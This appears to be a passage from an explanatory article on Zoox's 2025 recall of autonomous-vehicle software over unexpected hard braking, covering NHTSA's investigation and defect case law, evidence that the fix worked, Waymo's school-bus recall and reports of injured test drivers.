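| 15 July 2024 | Zoox tells NHTSA that new software for the Highlanders is on its way |
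| 30 July 2024 | The Highlanders get the new software and their containment ends |
| 7 November 2024 | The robotaxis get new software and the remaining containment ends |
| 4 March 2025 | Zoox and NHTSA meet about the updates |
| 6 March 2025 | Zoox's Safety Committee decides to file a recall |
| 13 March 2025 | Zoox files recall 25E019 |
| 31 March 2025 | NHTSA closes the investigation |

The chronology doesn't describe the containment. In a statement in The Robot Report, Zoox mentioned "operational mitigations" for the robotaxis and extra awareness training for safety drivers and the TeleGuidance operators, who advise the vehicles remotely. Operational mitigations could mean avoiding certain streets or driving at quieter times, but Zoox didn't specify. The robotaxis got their update 100 days after the Highlanders, and Zoox didn't explain why.

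Federal rules give a company five working days to report a safety defect after determining that one exists. Zoox filed on the fifth working day after its committee met, which was on time if the period began on 6 March. But Zoox had been installing the fix since July. If NHTSA had concluded that Zoox knew of a safety defect by then, the filing would have been more than seven months late. NHTSA did not raise this when it closed the case.

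### What the recall added

Recalls normally get repairs to people who don't know they need them, but Zoox owned every affected vehicle and had already updated them all. This recall therefore created a public record but repaired no vehicles. Claims Journal (2025) reported it on 19 March, more than four months after the last robotaxi was updated.

The recall also brought legal duties, which NHTSA listed in its acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025). Zoox had to file eight consecutive quarterly reports and send NHTSA copies of any notices about the recall. A company that has reported a defect may not sell vehicles that still have the defect or introduce them into interstate commerce. For Zoox, this mainly meant that it could not put a vehicle into service with the old software.

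The most useful thing a recall adds to a software update may be that NHTSA can later open a "recall query" to check whether the remedy was adequate. If a company updates its software without announcing it, the agency has no declared remedy to check.

The recall covered software released before 5 November 2024, on both kinds of vehicle. Zoox told NHTSA that neither error had occurred on a robotaxi, but according to The Robot Report, the robotaxis had run similar software. Since NHTSA treats faulty code as a defect in itself, the robotaxis belonged in the recall even if neither error had occurred on them. The absence of errors would mean more if the robotaxis had driven a long way, but Zoox didn't include their mileage in the chronology.

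In its letter, NHTSA gives a total of 258 units without dividing it between Highlanders and robotaxis. It had opened the case with an estimate of 500, and no public document explains the change. The 500 was most likely a rough guess that NHTSA replaced with Zoox's count. Zoox reported 270 vehicles in its next recall, filed in May 2025 over the wrong prediction in Las Vegas, so 258 was probably close to the whole fleet.

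### Whether the braking was a defect

Throughout the investigation, Zoox told NHTSA that in its "preliminary view" neither error was a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety, so it disputed both parts of the legal test. It argued that the likely harm was slight and that its vehicles would rarely encounter the situations that triggered the errors. The leading decisions on both parts of the test come from lawsuits between the government and General Motors, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided between 1975 and 1988.

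The "significant number of failures" test comes from the 1975 case, which was about pickup-truck wheels that broke. The court refused to set a percentage. Whether a number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how much the vehicle's safety depends on the part.

ODI had counted four collisions in a fleet of 258, or about one for every 65 vehicles. In a popular car model with 695,000 vehicles on the road, the same rate would mean more than 10,000 collisions. The comparison is unfair to Zoox, because a test vehicle probably spends much more of the day on the road than a private car, and because Zoox traced only two of the four collisions to the errors covered by the recall. Even so, the number is hard to call trivial, particularly for software that controls the brakes.

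Zoox's argument about severity resembles one that General Motors lost in 1977. A steering part called a pitman arm could snap in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. General Motors argued that the part mostly broke at low speed, such as when parking, and that few people had been hurt. The court still found an unreasonable risk, because a driver who cannot steer is in obvious danger. In another 1977 decision, about carburetors that could start engine fires, the court reasoned that the law exists to prevent serious injuries before they happen, so having few past injuries was a weak defense if more fires were bound to occur.

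Zoox could reply that hard braking is a different sort of hazard from a snapped steering arm, which nobody can do much about. People following a car are expected to leave it room to stop, and most hard stops end without a collision.

Zoox could also have drawn some support from the case the government lost in 1988, which was about braking. NHTSA had alleged that the rear wheels of General Motors' 1980 X-cars, a line of compacts, locked too early and made the cars skid. Because any car can skid, the government had to prove that a defect caused the skids owners had reported, and it failed. Proving that a defect caused hard braking is difficult for the same reason, since some hard braking is necessary. But Zoox had itself traced the two April stops to software errors and written new code to remove them, so NHTSA would have had much less to prove.

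NHTSA sometimes decides that a braking fault is not dangerous enough to pursue. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). When NHTSA opened that case, it had about 350 complaints and knew of no crashes or injuries. The Zoox investigation, by contrast, began with two collisions, and NHTSA then found two more.

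Zoox would probably have lost in court on whether there was a defect. It had a better argument that the risk was not unreasonable, at least at the speeds of the April crashes, though its description of the errors does not limit them to low speeds. No court considered either question. NHTSA refers to "the described defects" in its closing résumé, while Zoox refers only to "previously remedied software" in its chronology.

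In July 2026, Zoox recalled all its vehicles over a different fault, on less evidence than there was in the braking case. The chronology in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* begins with a single empty vehicle that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene.

### What "voluntary" means

Zoox described the recall as voluntary, which is legally correct because NHTSA never ordered it. But a company must recall a product once it concludes that the product has a safety defect, so the only voluntary step was reaching that conclusion. Zoox did so "in light of NHTSA's position", two days after meeting the agency, and also cited "the interest of promoting transparency". NHTSA hasn't published its position, but the sequence suggests that it considered the braking a safety defect and expected a recall.

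An email from a later case gives an idea of how NHTSA raises the question of a recall. While investigating robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, Tanya Topka, the ODI director who had approved the closing of the Zoox investigation, asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, "if so, does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?" She did not order a recall, but her office can escalate the case.

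Zoox had little reason to resist a recall. It had already paid for the new software, so filing meant some paperwork and bad publicity. Refusing could have led to an engineering analysis and perhaps a formal order. NHTSA was also still examining whether the robotaxi met federal standards, which may have made Zoox even less willing to contest a recall of 258 vehicles it had already updated.

### The evidence that the fix worked

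NHTSA said it closed the case because of the recall and ODI's analysis of the available data. Some of that data came from Zoox and, according to NHTSA, showed that the problem stopped once the vehicles had the new software. NHTSA also reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed.

The formal information request covered braking only up to 31 May 2024, two months before the Highlanders got their new software. The evidence about the update must therefore have come later, in the meetings that ran until February 2025 or in material supplied around the same time. NHTSA has not published that evidence, and the only public result is Zoox's statement that neither error recurred after 28 April 2024.

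That clean period began three months before the software update, so it is not a test of the new software. If it ran until the meeting of 12 February 2025, it lasted 290 days, and for the first 93 the Highlanders still had the old software and were under containment. Either the containment worked or the errors were too rare to show up in three months. If they were that rare, the clean months after the update are also weaker evidence that the update worked.

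The extra training also makes it harder to tell whether the fix worked. A safety driver who has learned to expect needless braking may take over before it happens, which keeps people safe but hides the fault. Drivers would still have had this training after the software update, so it could have kept the numbers down after July as well.

Starting the count on 28 April also creates a statistical problem. Two crashes in four days was probably an unlucky run, even for faulty software, and fewer crashes would usually follow with or without a fix.

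We would need the mileage to judge whether the quiet spell means much. Suppose the old software caused two events per million miles, at random and independently. The chance of seeing none in *m* million miles is then *e*^(−2*m*), where *e* is about 2.718. The table compares new software that is no better than the old with software that halves the rate. All the rates and distances are invented.

| Miles driven without an event | Chance if the rate is unchanged | Chance if the rate has halved |
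|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 61% | 78% |
| 1 million | 14% | 37% |
| 1.5 million | 5% | 22% |
| 3 million | 0.2% | 5% |

A million miles without a recurrence would be encouraging, but there would be about a one in seven chance of that happening even if the new software had fixed nothing. Ruling out a partial fix takes longer. Even after 1.5 million miles without a recurrence, it would remain quite plausible that the software had removed only half the problem.

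Zoox's test mileage in the months after the update would show which row is closest. The only public indication is the company's reference to "millions of miles" of fleet testing, reported in BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, and Zoox did not say how many of those miles it drove in that period.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what Zoox counted as an "occurrence". If it meant collisions, the table's low rates may be about right, and the clean record is only weak evidence that the fix worked. If it meant any needless hard braking of the two kinds, there should have been far more events before the fix, and their disappearance would be much stronger evidence. For example, if the old rate was 50 events per million miles and the fix changed nothing, the chance of driving 100,000 miles without an event would be less than 1%. NHTSA had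 asked for every braking event above 0.4 g, so ODI may well have seen the stronger kind of evidence. Zoox could also have run the April scenes through the new software to see whether it still braked, although a simulation cannot show how often similar scenes occur on the road.

The update probably fixed the two errors. Zoox knew what it was trying to correct, and ODI had access to much better data than the public does. But outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

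### Waymo's school-bus recall

NHTSA's dealings with Waymo show that a problem can remain after a software recall appears complete. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Like Zoox, Waymo owned all the vehicles and had updated them before it filed the recall on 10 December 2025.

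On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its opening document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reported.

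The query does not establish that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and a majority could reflect more driving or closer scrutiny after the update. Waymo says it has improved its vehicles' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. Still, incidents continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, is examining some of them, including two from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. NTSB lists the Austin school district as a party to that investigation.

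Waymo's problem came to light partly because other people could see it. Video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle going around a stopped bus, and the Austin district documented 19 violations. A Zoox vehicle that brakes too hard on an ordinary street leaves no such evidence unless somebody runs into it. Apart from Zoox's engineers, the company's test drivers are best placed to notice the hard braking.

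### Injured test drivers

In late August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published a review of injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Several outlets then repeated its findings. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash. At least 11 of the injuries were at Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

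These totals are little help in judging Zoox's recall because they combine two companies, include swerving as well as braking, and start before Zoox's update. Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate per mile.

Current Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that the Highlanders were still braking too hard as of July 2026, two years after the update, and could do so at basically any speed. According to BGR, they described cars stopping for road debris that wasn't there. They also described "nogo" events, in which the driving system shuts down because of an internal problem and the car stops abruptly.

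Neither description matches the recalled errors. In April 2024 the software was reacting to real people. Braking for imaginary debris suggests a perception fault, and a "nogo" shutdown sounds more like the system fault that stopped a Highlander mid-turn in February 2024. So the drivers could be right about the braking, and Zoox could also be right that it fixed the recalled defect. Zoox also says that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal for the distance driven.

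The recall dealt with two causes of needless braking. If the drivers' accounts are accurate, the Highlanders also braked needlessly for other reasons, which would be just as dangerous to a motorcyclist behind the car.

NHTSA does not appear to have taken further action on Zoox's braking since it closed the case. Zoox's other recalls in 2025 concerned different problems, including failing to detect a person lying beside the vehicle (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*) and crossing lane lines near intersections (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*).
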